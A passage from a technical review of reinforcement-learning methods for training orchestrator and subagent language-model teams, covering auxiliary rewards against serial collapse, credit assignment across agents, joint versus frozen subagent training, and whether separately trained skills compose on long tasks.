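The other reason for freezing the subagents is stability. If they were still learning, the orchestrator's past experience would become misleading as they improved, as happened to the manager in HIRO. With frozen subagents, an instruction corresponds to a fixed policy, as the classical theory of options assumes. However, Moonshot starts training with small subagents for efficiency and later switches to larger ones, so the orchestrator then has to learn what the larger models can do.

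### Two temporary rewards

An orchestrator rewarded only for the final result can learn never to delegate, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Early in training, its instructions to subagents are poor, so attempts that delegate may fail more often than attempts in which it does everything itself. Suppose two attempts in a group of eight delegate and fail, while three of the other six succeed. The average reward is 0.375, so both delegating attempts get an advantage of −0.375. Delegation then becomes less likely before the orchestrator has learned to do it well.

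To prevent it, Moonshot adds two terms to the reward for the result:

r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish

The performance reward, r_perf, scores the final result. The orchestrator receives the parallelism reward, r_parallel, for starting subagents. In the example above, a bonus of 0.6 for each of the two delegating attempts would raise the group's average to 0.525 and give each of those attempts an advantage of +0.075.

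But the orchestrator can also earn this bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully. This is pseudo-parallelism, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The finish reward, r_finish, counters it by rewarding the orchestrator when subagents complete their subtasks. An orchestrator that assigns twenty vague or impossible tasks would earn little from this term. However, a completed subtask may still be useless, and an orchestrator could earn the full finish reward by having twenty subagents each look up today's date.

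Neither extra reward is a potential difference, so either could change which policy is best. Suppose the orchestrator answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time when it delegates. If delegating earns a combined bonus of 0.2, its average reward is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for working alone, so training favours the less accurate method. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, which leaves only the performance reward by the end of training. Working alone then earns the higher reward, but the orchestrator will switch to it only if enough training remains for it to try working alone often enough to learn that this is better.

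Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour delegation, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent working in sequence struggles to finish these within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts do not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose smoothly.

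### Counting critical steps

Moonshot limits the length of an attempt by its critical steps, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and it may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. The count for stage t is

S_main(t) + max S_sub,i(t)

where S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and the maximum runs over the subagents in the group. Adding up all the stages gives the critical steps for the attempt.

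If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 53 steps but only 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If it had split the longest subtask into two independent halves of 15 steps, the total would still be 53, but the critical steps would fall to 16. Adding a subagent that took 25 steps and found nothing would raise the original total to 78 and leave the critical steps at 31. The measure therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, but it doesn't penalize wasted work that runs alongside a slower subagent. This makes it a poor guide to the total number of tokens a swarm uses.

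Tasks whose parts depend on each other gain little from delegation. If each of the ten stages of the database job takes 40 steps and depends on the previous one, a single agent finishes in 400 steps. An orchestrator that delegates each stage needs 10 × 41 = 410 critical steps. If two stages can run in parallel, it needs 9 × 41 = 369.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp contains difficult web research questions. WideSearch requires agents to collect large sets of facts, and its F1 score combines the share of required items an agent finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Moonshot built the third itself from tasks such as bulk downloads and writing documents of more than 100,000 words.

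| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that discards old history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from handling long histories better. The ordinary single agent fails any question that overfills its context of 256,000 tokens. Letting it discard its history when the context gets too long closes 14.3 points of its 17.8-point gap with the swarm. The swarm has less need to discard anything, because each subagent works in its own context and the orchestrator receives only what the subagent returns. The swarm also used far fewer critical steps than the agent that discards its history. Of the three benchmarks, WideSearch is probably the fairest comparison, because its scores average four runs, while Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once and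 designed its own benchmark to reward parallel work.

The swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's grew from about 0.6 to 1.6 times. By these figures the swarm's time more than doubled, although Moonshot describes it as nearly constant.

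None of this isolates the effect of the training, because Moonshot does not report how well an untrained orchestrator does with the same tools. *Kimi K2.5* also gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, no schedule for reducing them and no exact formulas for the parallelism and finish rewards. It includes no experiment that leaves out either reward. Serial collapse and pseudo-parallelism are plausible failures, but outsiders cannot tell how often they occurred or how well the extra rewards prevented them.

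According to Kimi's product announcement, a K2.5 swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make more than 1,500 tool calls. Zhang reports that a later model, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These are the company's own figures for the deployed product. They do not show whether Moonshot changed how it trains the orchestrator, because the same training method could support a larger swarm.

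### What the orchestrator decides

Other research groups give the orchestrator different decisions to make. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer, and it never runs a command itself. Each delegation creates a new subagent from an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and a model.

Subagents may do better when the orchestrator selects the context each one receives. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They report 96% accuracy when the orchestrator selected the context, 84% when it passed on everything, and 86% when it passed on only the instruction. But their scores for each difficulty level combine to overall accuracies of 92%, 84% and 84%, in the same order. By those figures, selecting the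 context led by only four questions, which could be chance.

Puppeteer (Dang et al., 2025) also learns its orchestration policy from execution results. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) group it with methods that decide one small subtask at a time, and argue that it is hard to assign credit to the decisions in a long chain. Their orchestrator first sets a milestone, such as a tested schema for the new database. It then writes a plan for that milestone, assigning each subtask to a subagent and listing the other subtasks whose results that subtask needs. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator sees the results before it sets the next milestone, so it never has to plan the whole job in advance.

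By contrast, in *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator writes the complete plan before any work begins. For each agent, the plan specifies a role with specific duties, a capacity level that determines which model does the work, and the other agents whose output it receives. A program checks the plan and rejects it if, for example, it refers to an agent that does not exist.

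In most of these systems the orchestrator cannot change a delegation once the subagent has started. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction in a system called POrchestra. A subagent that lacks a tool or finds its task unclear can pause, describe the problem and ask for a different subgoal, more context, other tools or more steps. The orchestrator can then revise the subagent's setup or stop it.

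Feng and colleagues use a probability bound to show that waiting for a subagent to finish can make the orchestrator respond to problems too late. Suppose a subagent works for 40 steps before it returns, something goes wrong at a random step, and the orchestrator must respond within 5 steps to save the work. If the orchestrator hears from the subagent only at the end, it has a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of responding in time.

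Researchers have focused less on training the orchestrator to decide when to finish. None of the works in Zhang's pool in May 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train this decision.

### Finding the decision that mattered

If all of an orchestrator's delegations share one reward, it is hard to tell which ones helped, even when there are only a few. The systems differ in which reward signals they add to the final result or use in its place.

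| System | Training signal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | Imitation of 2,000 recorded examples | GAIA accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5% |
| Puppeteer | Results of execution | 14.3% on GAIA, in Liu and colleagues' tests |
| E³-Orch | Performance, cost and completeness of each decision | 20.5% on GAIA, in the same tests |
| COLLATOR | Result and cost of the plan, plus comparisons with edited plans | Highest average among the multi-agent methods tested on six short benchmarks |
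| POrchestra | Final result, plus requests from subagents | Success 10.0% higher, in relative terms, than with other training methods |

The GAIA scores for AOrchestra and E³-Orch are not comparable, because AOrchestra's subagents used the much stronger model Gemini-3-Flash.

Liu and colleagues compare alternative decisions from the same starting point. They run several complete attempts. Then they pick a milestone or plan within an attempt, keep everything before it, generate a replacement and run the rest of the task again. Repeating this produces a tree of attempts that share their early history. The tree creates shared states deliberately, whereas GiGPO relies on separate attempts happening to reach the same state. Liu and colleagues restart from only a random selection of milestones and plans, which takes fewer runs than restarting from every decision.

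Each milestone or plan then receives three rewards. The completeness reward is 1 if the decision has the right format and the subagents can carry it out, and 0 otherwise. The cost reward compares its later cost with that of the alternatives from the same point. The performance reward depends on how many of the attempts that followed from the decision succeeded, but it is not the success rate. For k successes in n attempts, it is

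R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts. A decision with no successes gets 0.5. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, while two successes in four give 0.92, because two successes are stronger evidence that the decision can work. The success rate would have ranked these two decisions the other way round. The formula also hardly distinguishes good decisions from very good ones, since four successes in four attempts give 0.996.

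The method standardises each reward separately before adding them with fixed weights. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both orchestrator and subagents, replacing the tree with independent attempts lowered average scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points on each of three benchmark groups. Using the plain success rate instead of the formula lowered them by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Removing the cost reward lowered performance by less than 2 points but increased the subagents' token use by 24% to 82%. E³-Orch beat the strongest competing method on each benchmark by 0.7 to 3.8 points, so the tree accounts for much of its lead. The benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, household tasks and research questions, which are all far shorter than a job of several hours.

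Chen and colleagues change one part of a plan at a time and compare the rewards. Each plan gets a reward for its result and efficiency, minus penalties for the number of agents and connections and for the length of the longest chain. An edit might remove a connection, replace an agent's specific duties with generic ones or move the agent to a cheaper model. If the original plan gets a reward of 1.10 and the version with the cheaper model gets 1.15, training makes the cheaper choice more likely. This comparison affects only the words that specify the model, and the reward for the whole plan still trains everything else.

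Such a comparison can be misleading by chance. If two plans each succeed half the time and each runs once, only one succeeds in half of all comparisons. The rewards then differ greatly even though the edit had no effect. These errors average out over many comparisons, but on long tasks each comparison requires running another complete plan. Chen and colleagues tested COLLATOR on short question sets and programming exercises, where these extra runs are practical.

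Feng and colleagues obtain their extra signal without rerunning the task. Suppose the orchestrator in the database job delegates the data conversion but leaves out the password, so the subagent has to request it. The orchestrator's own model reviews the episode and judges whether the original delegation was at fault. If it was, the model writes a correction, such as "include the password". The method adds this correction to the original situation, records the model's resulting probabilities, and trains the same model to match them without the correction. If the subagent requested a change only because the user had altered the requirements, the method should not treat the delegation as faulty.

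This signal depends on subagents noticing their own difficulties. A subagent that silently drops a column has nothing to ask for.

### A planner trained apart from its executor

Ruan and colleagues trained their orchestrator without any reward from the tasks it planned. They used Gemini-3-Flash to record about 2,000 examples of orchestration, then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the decisions in them. The executor, which carries out each subtask, was Gemini-3-Flash and did not change. This method, supervised fine-tuning, avoids the shortage of successes because every recorded decision is a training example. But the orchestrator learns to copy another orchestrator's decisions, whether or not they were the best ones for the task.

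The executor correctly answered 81 of the 165 questions in the GAIA validation set when it worked alone as a simple agent. It answered 94 with the untrained Qwen3-8B as its planner and 113 after Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned, so a planner much weaker than its executor could still help. When Gemini-3-Flash was both planner and executor, the total was 132.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from making more attempts rather than from better planning. The trained planner made 56% more attempts at subtasks than the untrained one, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Ruan and colleagues did not test whether the untrained planner would do as well with a larger budget.

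### What freezing gives up

A frozen subagent is easy to replace. Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct subagents, then replaced them with GPT-5-mini subagents without further training. The orchestrator's GAIA score rose from 20.5% to 45.7%, which was still higher than other orchestration methods scored with the same subagents. The way it had learned to divide tasks therefore carried over to the stronger model.

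The same experiment shows how much the score depends on the subagents' skill. GPT-5-mini working alone as a simple agent scored 29.1%, well above the trained orchestrator with its original subagents. Ruan and colleagues found a similar dependence when they kept Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator and changed only the executor. GAIA accuracy was 80.0% with Gemini-3-Flash as the executor and 60.6% with the smaller Claude-4.5-haiku.

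Training the orchestrator does not improve the subagents' skills. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, E³-Orch reached 70.2% with frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct subagents. The same model reached 85.4% when Peng and colleagues trained it directly on the tasks with ordinary GRPO, and HiPER scored higher still. The setups differ, because Liu and colleagues trained E³-Orch on a mixture of tasks, and Peng and colleagues' prompts listed every available action. Still, the comparison suggests that when a subagent lacks a basic skill, training the subagent can improve results more than training the orchestrator.

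An orchestrator can get better results from frozen subagents by checking their work and retrying failed stages. Suppose each subagent in the database job completes its stage half the time. If the orchestrator recognised every failure and allowed up to four independent attempts per stage, each stage would succeed 93.75% of the time and the whole job about 52% of the time, compared with one job in 1,024 without retries. But retries don't help with a stage that the subagents can never complete. Improving the subagents at that stage means training them too, which brings back the credit and stability problems that Moonshot froze them to avoid.

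## What changes when orchestrator and subagents are trained together?

Training the subagents on the result of the whole task could teach them skills they lack and how to write reports the orchestrator can use. But each agent's environment would then change as the others learn, and all of them would have to share one reward.

### Learning among other learners

An orchestrator's subagents are part of its environment, which changes as they train. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds at a stage 60% of the time when it works alone and 40% of the time when it delegates, so training makes delegation less likely. If the subagents then improve until delegating would succeed 80% of the time, the orchestrator will be delegating too rarely. This may be slow to correct, because the subagents get little practice when the orchestrator rarely delegates.

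The subagents' environment changes too. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) trains a team in which a leader divides a question among searchers and an answerer writes the final answer. When the leader learns to divide questions differently, the searchers receive kinds of subtasks they have not practised. All three roles also share one language model, so an update for one role changes the other two.

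Old rollouts become misleading for the same reason, as they did for HIRO's manager. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent and a subagent on separate servers. An early version of the method used older data and did not match the two agents' samples. A later version, which matched the samples and kept the data closer to the current models' behaviour, earned higher rewards in training.

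### Two errors of a shared reward

If a trainer applies GRPO with an outcome reward to a whole team, every agent in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose two searchers and an answerer work on a question in four rollouts, two of which succeed, so the advantage is +1 in the successful rollouts and −1 in the failed ones. In one failed rollout, searcher A finds the right date but the answerer copies it wrongly, so A gets −1 for a good report. In one successful rollout, searcher B returns an empty report but still gets +1, because A's report is enough to answer the question.

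These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, as they do for the turns of a single agent. But if a searcher's work makes no difference to the result, its average credit is zero whether it works or idles, so training doesn't reinforce working. In a large team, each agent's effect is also small compared with the random variation from the other agents.

### Can a final reward favour a weak component?

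In *HieraMAS*, Yao, Li and Shen (2026) argue that a final reward alone can train a weak component in the wrong direction. Their system has fixed roles, such as solver and inspector. Training adjusts a selector that chooses which language models fill each role, but does not change the models. The selector learns by policy gradient, with the reward in place of the advantage.

Suppose the inspector's models give a wrong answer, but other agents correct it and the system earns a positive final reward. The update then makes the same choice of models more likely for that role. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues grade each role's own output and mix the two rewards:

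R_mixed = α·R_role + (1 − α)·R_final

If R_role is negative and R_final is positive, the mixed reward is negative only when α is above R_final / (R_final − R_role). In one of the paper's illustrations, the final reward is 0.92 and the mixed reward is −0.23. If α is 0.5 there, as in training, the role's own reward would be −1.38, and any α above 0.4 would make the mixed reward negative.

One assumption behind the argument is that a trainer can grade a role's output against the correct final answer. Yao and colleagues cannot do this for planners and critics, so they set α to zero for those roles and use only the final reward. A trainer would have the same problem with an orchestrator.

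The proof also concerns the choice made in one run, not the average over many. Suppose the system succeeds 90% of the time with a good model in the role and 60% with a weak one, and the selector picks each half the time. The average reward is then 0.15 above the overall average of 0.75 with the good model and 0.15 below it with the weak one, so the final reward still favours the good model. If the other agents always compensate for the weak model, both models do equally well, and the final reward neither corrects the weak component nor systematically favours it. Yao and colleagues' main ablation removes the choice of both models and communication links, so it does not measure how much the role rewards help.

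### Separate advantages for each agent

Hong and colleagues also mix local and team rewards, but they use them to train the language models. Their method, M-GRPO, gives the main agent 0.9 points for a correct final answer and 0.1 for the right format. The subagent, which searches and reads web pages, has its own model and a reward with three parts:

- 0.1 for the right format
- 0.4 if the main agent's final answer is correct
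- up to 0.5 for the quality of its work, as judged by a language model

An output in the wrong format earns nothing. If the judge gives either full marks or none, a good report earns 1.0 in a successful rollout and 0.6 in a failed one, while a poor report earns 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. In a group with one of each, the good report in the failed rollout has an advantage of +0.16 and the poor report in the successful one has −0.16. The reward therefore narrowly corrects both errors. Hong and colleagues say that more weight on the final answer would add noise, while more weight on the judge would let subagents pursue scores that do not help the team. They report no tests of other weights.

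M-GRPO compares the main agent's rewards only with each other, and does the same for the subagent's. Rollouts contain different numbers of subagent calls, so it copies or drops calls at random until each rollout has eight. If the main agent delegates only once, that call counts eight times. This keeps the batches the same size but gives a single lucky or unlucky report more influence.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) also normalises rewards separately for each agent. The benefit is clearest for an agent that is called only when things go wrong. Suppose an orchestrator makes ten attempts at a job and calls a checker in five of them. Two of those five succeed, while four of the other five do. If rewards are normalised over all ten attempts, the checker gets +0.82 for each success and −1.22 for each failure, an average of −0.41 over its five attempts. If they are normalised over only the checker's five attempts,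 it gets +1.22 for each success and −0.82 for each failure, an average of zero.

The overall shift averages out over enough rollouts, but it makes each update noisier. In *Dr. MAS*, training with a mean and standard deviation shared by all agents was unstable and improved slowly. Using each agent's own mean or standard deviation helped, and using both gave the most stable training and the best final result. With one Qwen3-8B model in all roles, using both beat Stronger-MAS, another method for training agents together, by 2.5 to 4.8 points on three math problem sets. With separate models, it beat Stronger-MAS on two of the three.

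However, normalising per agent does not identify which agents helped. If searcher B does nothing in a successful rollout, it still gets a positive advantage because its reward is compared with those from its own failed rollouts.

### One model in both roles

*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both planner and worker, with a different prompt for each role. The method, MATPO, needs memory for only one model. It compares the planner's final rewards within a group and gives each planner's advantage to all the workers it called.

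When one model writes all the text in a rollout, the rollout's probability includes both the planner's and the workers' tokens, so the policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the same final reward. The update is correct on average, but it still reinforces bad work in successful rollouts and penalizes good work in failed ones.

Many of Mo and colleagues' findings concern communication between the planner and its workers. MATPO worked better when each worker ended with a summary, because raw output could end in an unfinished tool call or include reasoning that distracted the planner. Repeating the user's original question in the worker's prompt also helped. The planner sometimes flagged a mistake in a worker's report but then accepted the report anyway. Mo and colleagues suspect this happened because the report was formatted as a user message, which the model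 tends to accept.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) lets a single agent decide when to branch off from its main thread to work on a subtask and when to return. After each return, the system folds away the branch's history, so the main thread stays short. Training covers the main thread and the branches together, and adds token-level rewards to guide when the agent branches and returns.

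Folding also changes what the agent sees later. If the model learns to write shorter summaries, for example, it makes its next decisions with less information, even though the task is the same. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao et al., 2025) points out that the agent's observations therefore depend on its own changing policy, which standard reinforcement learning does not allow for. A single agent can thus have the same difficulty as a team. FoldAct computes separate losses for summaries and for other actions, and penalises differences between the model's behaviour with the folded history and with the full one. It also trains on only some segments of each rollout, which helped make training 5.19 times as fast.

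### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, addresses free-riding directly. It asks how much the result improves when an agent joins the team, and averages this over every order in which the agents could join. For agents A and B,

credit of A = ½·[v(A) − v(none)] + ½·[v(A,B) − v(B)]

where v is the score of a team in which only the listed agents take part. Suppose a planner and a searcher together score 0.8. The planner alone scores 0.3, the searcher alone 0.1, and a team with neither scores 0. The planner's credit is ½·0.3 + ½·(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. The searcher's is ½·0.1 + ½·(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3. The two credits add up to the team's score.

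If the searcher never changes the result, its credit is zero. If it lowers the result, so that the pair scores only 0.2 and the searcher alone scores 0, its credit is −0.05, whereas a shared reward would have given it 0.2.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate these scores for language-model agents. The trainer replays a recorded rollout up to the missing agent's first turn. From there, the missing agent does nothing or a frozen model takes its place, and the other agents continue. The credits add up to the team's full score only if the team scores zero with every agent replaced, and a capable frozen model might score above zero.

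Yang and colleagues claim that an agent gets almost no credit for copying another agent's work. This holds for an agent that can only copy. But if two agents can each solve the task alone, and the score is 1 whether one or both take part, each gets a credit of 0.5, so duplicated work is still rewarded. For failed rollouts, where there is no reward to divide, they propose finding the first error and rewarding later attempts to repair it. They present all of this as theory, without experiments.

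*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that uses Shapley credit to reward a planner and its workers individually. It tests SHARP on five benchmarks, including web research and questions about documents. One of the baselines is MATPO, which gives every worker the planner's advantage.

The main obstacle on long jobs is computation. The number of possible teams grows from four with two agents to 1,024 with ten, and the trainer must rerun part of the job for each one. Sampling some of these teams would take less computation but make the credit noisier. Fewer methods give credit to anything smaller than a whole agent. Of the 84 works in Zhang's review, 23 give reward or credit to agents, 10 to roles, and only two to single messages.

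### A teacher for the searchers

Sun and colleagues avoid dividing the final reward among the searchers. Their method, MultiAgent-OPD, has two stages, both starting from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

1. They train a simpler team in which one searcher passes its report straight to an answerer. Most of the searcher's reward comes from whether the final answer is correct. They then freeze the result as a teacher.
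2. They train the full team of leader, searchers and answerer. The leader's reward is 90% for a correct answer from the team and up to 10% for the amount of searching. The answerer's reward depends on its own answers, and the searchers learn from the teacher.

The teacher reads what a searcher has read and written so far, and gives a probability for each token that the searcher produced. That token's advantage is

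A = 0.01 × log(teacher's probability / searcher's probability)

A token's advantage is about +0.007 if the teacher gives it a probability of 60% and the searcher gave it 30%, and about −0.014 if the teacher gives it 10% and the searcher gave it 40%. This is on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to the model's own text.

The searchers therefore get a signal on every token, even when all the rollouts in a group fail. The signal also adapts when the leader sets new kinds of subtasks, because the teacher responds to whatever the searcher is working on. But the signal measures how closely the searcher agrees with the teacher, not whether the searcher's report helped the team. The teacher also learned to search by answering whole questions, so it might be a poor guide to the narrower subtasks that a leader sets.

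Sun and colleagues tested the team on 5,000 questions from seven datasets, with four attempts at each. Its average accuracy was 38.68%, compared with 36.07% for the simpler team from stage one, a gain of 2.61 points (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.73). The same hierarchy reached 34.62% when its searchers learned from a mixture of final rewards and a language model's judgments, much as in M-GRPO. That version more often failed to give a usable answer. If all its missing answers had been correct, its score would have nearly matched MultiAgent-OPD's.

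They also changed what the searchers learned from, while training the leader and answerer as before:

| Searchers' training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher trained on the task | 38.68% |
| No direct signal | 29.82% |
| Untrained model as teacher | 29.50% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 17.78% |
| No training of any role | 28.60% |

Training the searchers on the final answer alone left the team far worse than no training. After training, the searchers made no searches in 20,000 test runs, yet in more than 99% of runs they still wrote reports and the team still gave an answer. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the share of runs without a search jumped from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% at step 400.

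Sun and colleagues do not identify the cause. Searching may have made it harder to finish. At step 300, half of the runs produced a final answer, while at step 400 almost all did. Because of the collapse, the comparison in the table also depends on which checkpoint is used. All the trained versions in it ran for 500 steps, but the version trained on final answers did best at step 200, with 30.9% on the separate questions, before falling to 19.2%. Using an earlier checkpoint would probably have narrowed the gap.

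MultiAgent-OPD made 5.39 searches per question, compared with 2.86 for the simpler team, and read more than twice as many tokens. Sun and colleagues did not test whether its gain over that team holds when both have equal search budgets. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

### Adding subtasks gradually

*ProST* (2025) trains on recorded examples instead of live rollouts, which avoids both a shared reward and a changing environment. Its orchestrator, executor and critic each learn to imitate their part of successful solutions to tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. Ordinary fine-tuning of this kind left more errors in the middle subtasks than in the first and last ones.

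ProST adds subtasks to training gradually. In an example with six subtasks and five passes through the data, the first pass trains only on the second and third subtasks, leaving out a routine login. Later passes add the remaining subtasks in order, and the last pass covers the whole solution. The order matters because later subtasks often use earlier results. For example, an agent must retrieve a contact list before it can choose whom to message.

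With 7-billion-parameter models in all three roles, the team completed 30.4% of tasks, compared with 25.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 14-billion-parameter models, the figures were 42.3% and 35.7%. However, the share of scenarios in which the larger team completed every related task stayed at 26.8%. These comparisons show that training order can matter, but they do not show whether the roles should be trained together. An executor trained by imitation is also never trained on the mistakes its own orchestrator will make.

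### Does joint training beat freezing the subagents?

Few studies hold the model and training data constant and change only whether the subagents learn. The clearest example is by Hong and colleagues, who first trained a main agent and a subagent on simple questions, mainly to teach them the answer format. They then continued training from that checkpoint on harder questions, updating either both agents or only the main one. All the agents started from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

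Updating both the orchestrator and the subagents gave better results on GAIA and two other web research benchmarks throughout the second stage. A single agent trained with GRPO did worst in training. Hong and colleagues show these results only as curves, without final scores. Each point averages three test runs, but that average does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

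The comparison supports training the subagent, but not necessarily training it jointly with the orchestrator. The frozen subagent had practised only on simple questions, while the jointly trained one also practised on hard ones. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the extra practice rather than from joint training. Testing this would require a third version, in which the subagent trains alone on hard subtasks and is then frozen and used with the same orchestrator.

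Other results also don't settle whether joint training itself helps. Mo and colleagues report that MATPO scored 42.6% on 103 text questions from GAIA, 33.0% on WebWalkerQA and 63.6% on FRAMES. The same model, trained as a single agent with GRPO on the same data, scored 32.2%, 30.1% and 56.2%. But MATPO also divided the work between two roles and kept long web pages out of the planner's context, which could help without any joint training.

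In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the version with the untrained model as teacher comes closest to having frozen subagents, because its searchers learn to stay close to their original behaviour. It scored 9.18 points below the full method. But the full method's teacher had already trained on the task, so this gap too may reflect skills learned in the simpler team. Sun and colleagues could have tested this by using that teacher, frozen, as the searcher under a trained leader, but they report no such version.

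## Do separately trained skills combine into competence on long tasks?

Separate training only helps with a long task if the model can combine what it learned on the parts. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained one copy of a model on single operations on data structures such as lists and trees, and another copy on sequences of those operations. Both copies trained with GRPO and an outcome reward for the same number of steps.

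Training on single operations often made the model better at them but did not reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. He et al. call this the decomposed-to-composed asymmetry.

### Three levels of composition

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A single-operation question might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which makes [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1. The model has to keep track of the list through every change, and the reward depends only on the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

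Problems had a length of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in testing. The length is the number of items in the structure at the start, and for sequences it is also the number of operations. He and colleagues compared the two versions at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Task | Effect of single-operation training on whole tasks | Effect of whole-task training on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
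| One skill repeated | A series of insertions | Slight gain | Clear gain |
| Skills alternating | Insertions and deletions in random order | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Branches merging | Building a segment tree | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | Much higher accuracy, but a steep fall with length |

To build a segment tree, the model repeatedly halves a list until each piece holds one number, then merges summaries of the pieces until it has one for the whole list. Each merge needs results from two branches, and the model may have written one of them much earlier in its answer.

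He and colleagues plotted accuracy curves averaged over three training runs. For alternating skills, they also counted how often each sequence switched between insertion and deletion. The version trained on single operations scored close to the untrained model regardless of the number of switches, so it had apparently learned nothing about switching between the skills. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same asymmetry on alternating skills.

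Although both versions trained for the same number of steps, the one trained on sequences got more practice. Each step used 128 questions with five rollouts each, so 30 steps produced 19,200 rollouts. That is 19,200 operations for the version trained on single operations, and 96,000 to 192,000 for the version trained on sequences of 5 to 10. But when skills alternated, the two versions did about equally well on single operations, so the extra practice probably doesn't explain the gap on sequences.

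The segment tree result shows that a model can perform every part almost perfectly and still fail at the whole, but it provides little evidence about what training on the parts can teach. All versions, including the untrained model, scored near the maximum on the single operations involved. If the untrained model got 98% of them right, about 90% of its groups of five rollouts would contain no failure, and those groups would provide no training signal for GRPO. The single-operation version would then have received hardly any training.

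Training on sequences did not teach a model skills it lacked entirely. A model trained to build one-dimensional search trees improved only slightly at building a two-dimensional kind, which needs an extra operation. Training directly on the two-dimensional kind helped much more.

### Error compounding and coverage shift

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a whole task of T steps:

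P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it trained on. C is the coverage factor, which measures how well that training covers the situations in a whole task. A situation c consists of the operations the model could perform next and their inputs. If q(c) is its share of the training examples, and μ_t(c) is the probability of meeting it at step t when there have been no earlier mistakes, then

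C = max over c of [μ₁(c) + μ₂(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c)

If the training examples contain every situation exactly as often as whole tasks do, C equals T, its lowest possible value. A model with a 1% error rate then fails a 20-step task at most 20% of the time. This is ordinary error compounding, and if the errors were independent, the model would fail 18% of the time.

Coverage shift makes the bound worse. Suppose one situation comes up once in every 20-step task but makes up only 0.5% of the training examples. A model that always fails in that situation, and only there, gets 99.5% of the training examples right but fails every whole task. The coverage factor is 1/0.005 = 200, so the bound on the task failure rate is 200 × 0.005 = 1, which equals the model's actual failure rate.

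Alternating skills can create such situations because one skill has to work on what another has produced. Branches also require the model to choose among several operations that are ready at once, a choice that single-operation questions never include. The bound then no longer applies, and even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the whole task.

If a wrong first step always ruins the task, good performance on whole tasks implies good performance on any operation that often comes first. Errors don't compound when inferring first-step accuracy from whole-task accuracy, so a model that fails 10% of whole tasks gets the first step wrong at most 10% of the time.

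The theory shows that accuracy on the parts cannot guarantee accuracy on the whole, but a model trained on the parts may still do much better than the bound. The theory also assumes that the model performs an operation as reliably inside a long question as it does alone, which may be false even for these simple tasks. Training on single operations should prepare the model fairly well for lists that arise partway through a sequence, since they are like any other list. Some of the observed gap may therefore come from a problem the theory leaves out, such as the model losing its place in the instructions.

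### Where one skill ends and the next begins

Roboticists knew about this problem before language-model agents existed. A robot might learn to grasp a cup and, separately, to pour from one. If it has only practised pouring from upright cups, it may fail to pour when it has grasped the cup at a tilt, even though both skills pass their own tests.

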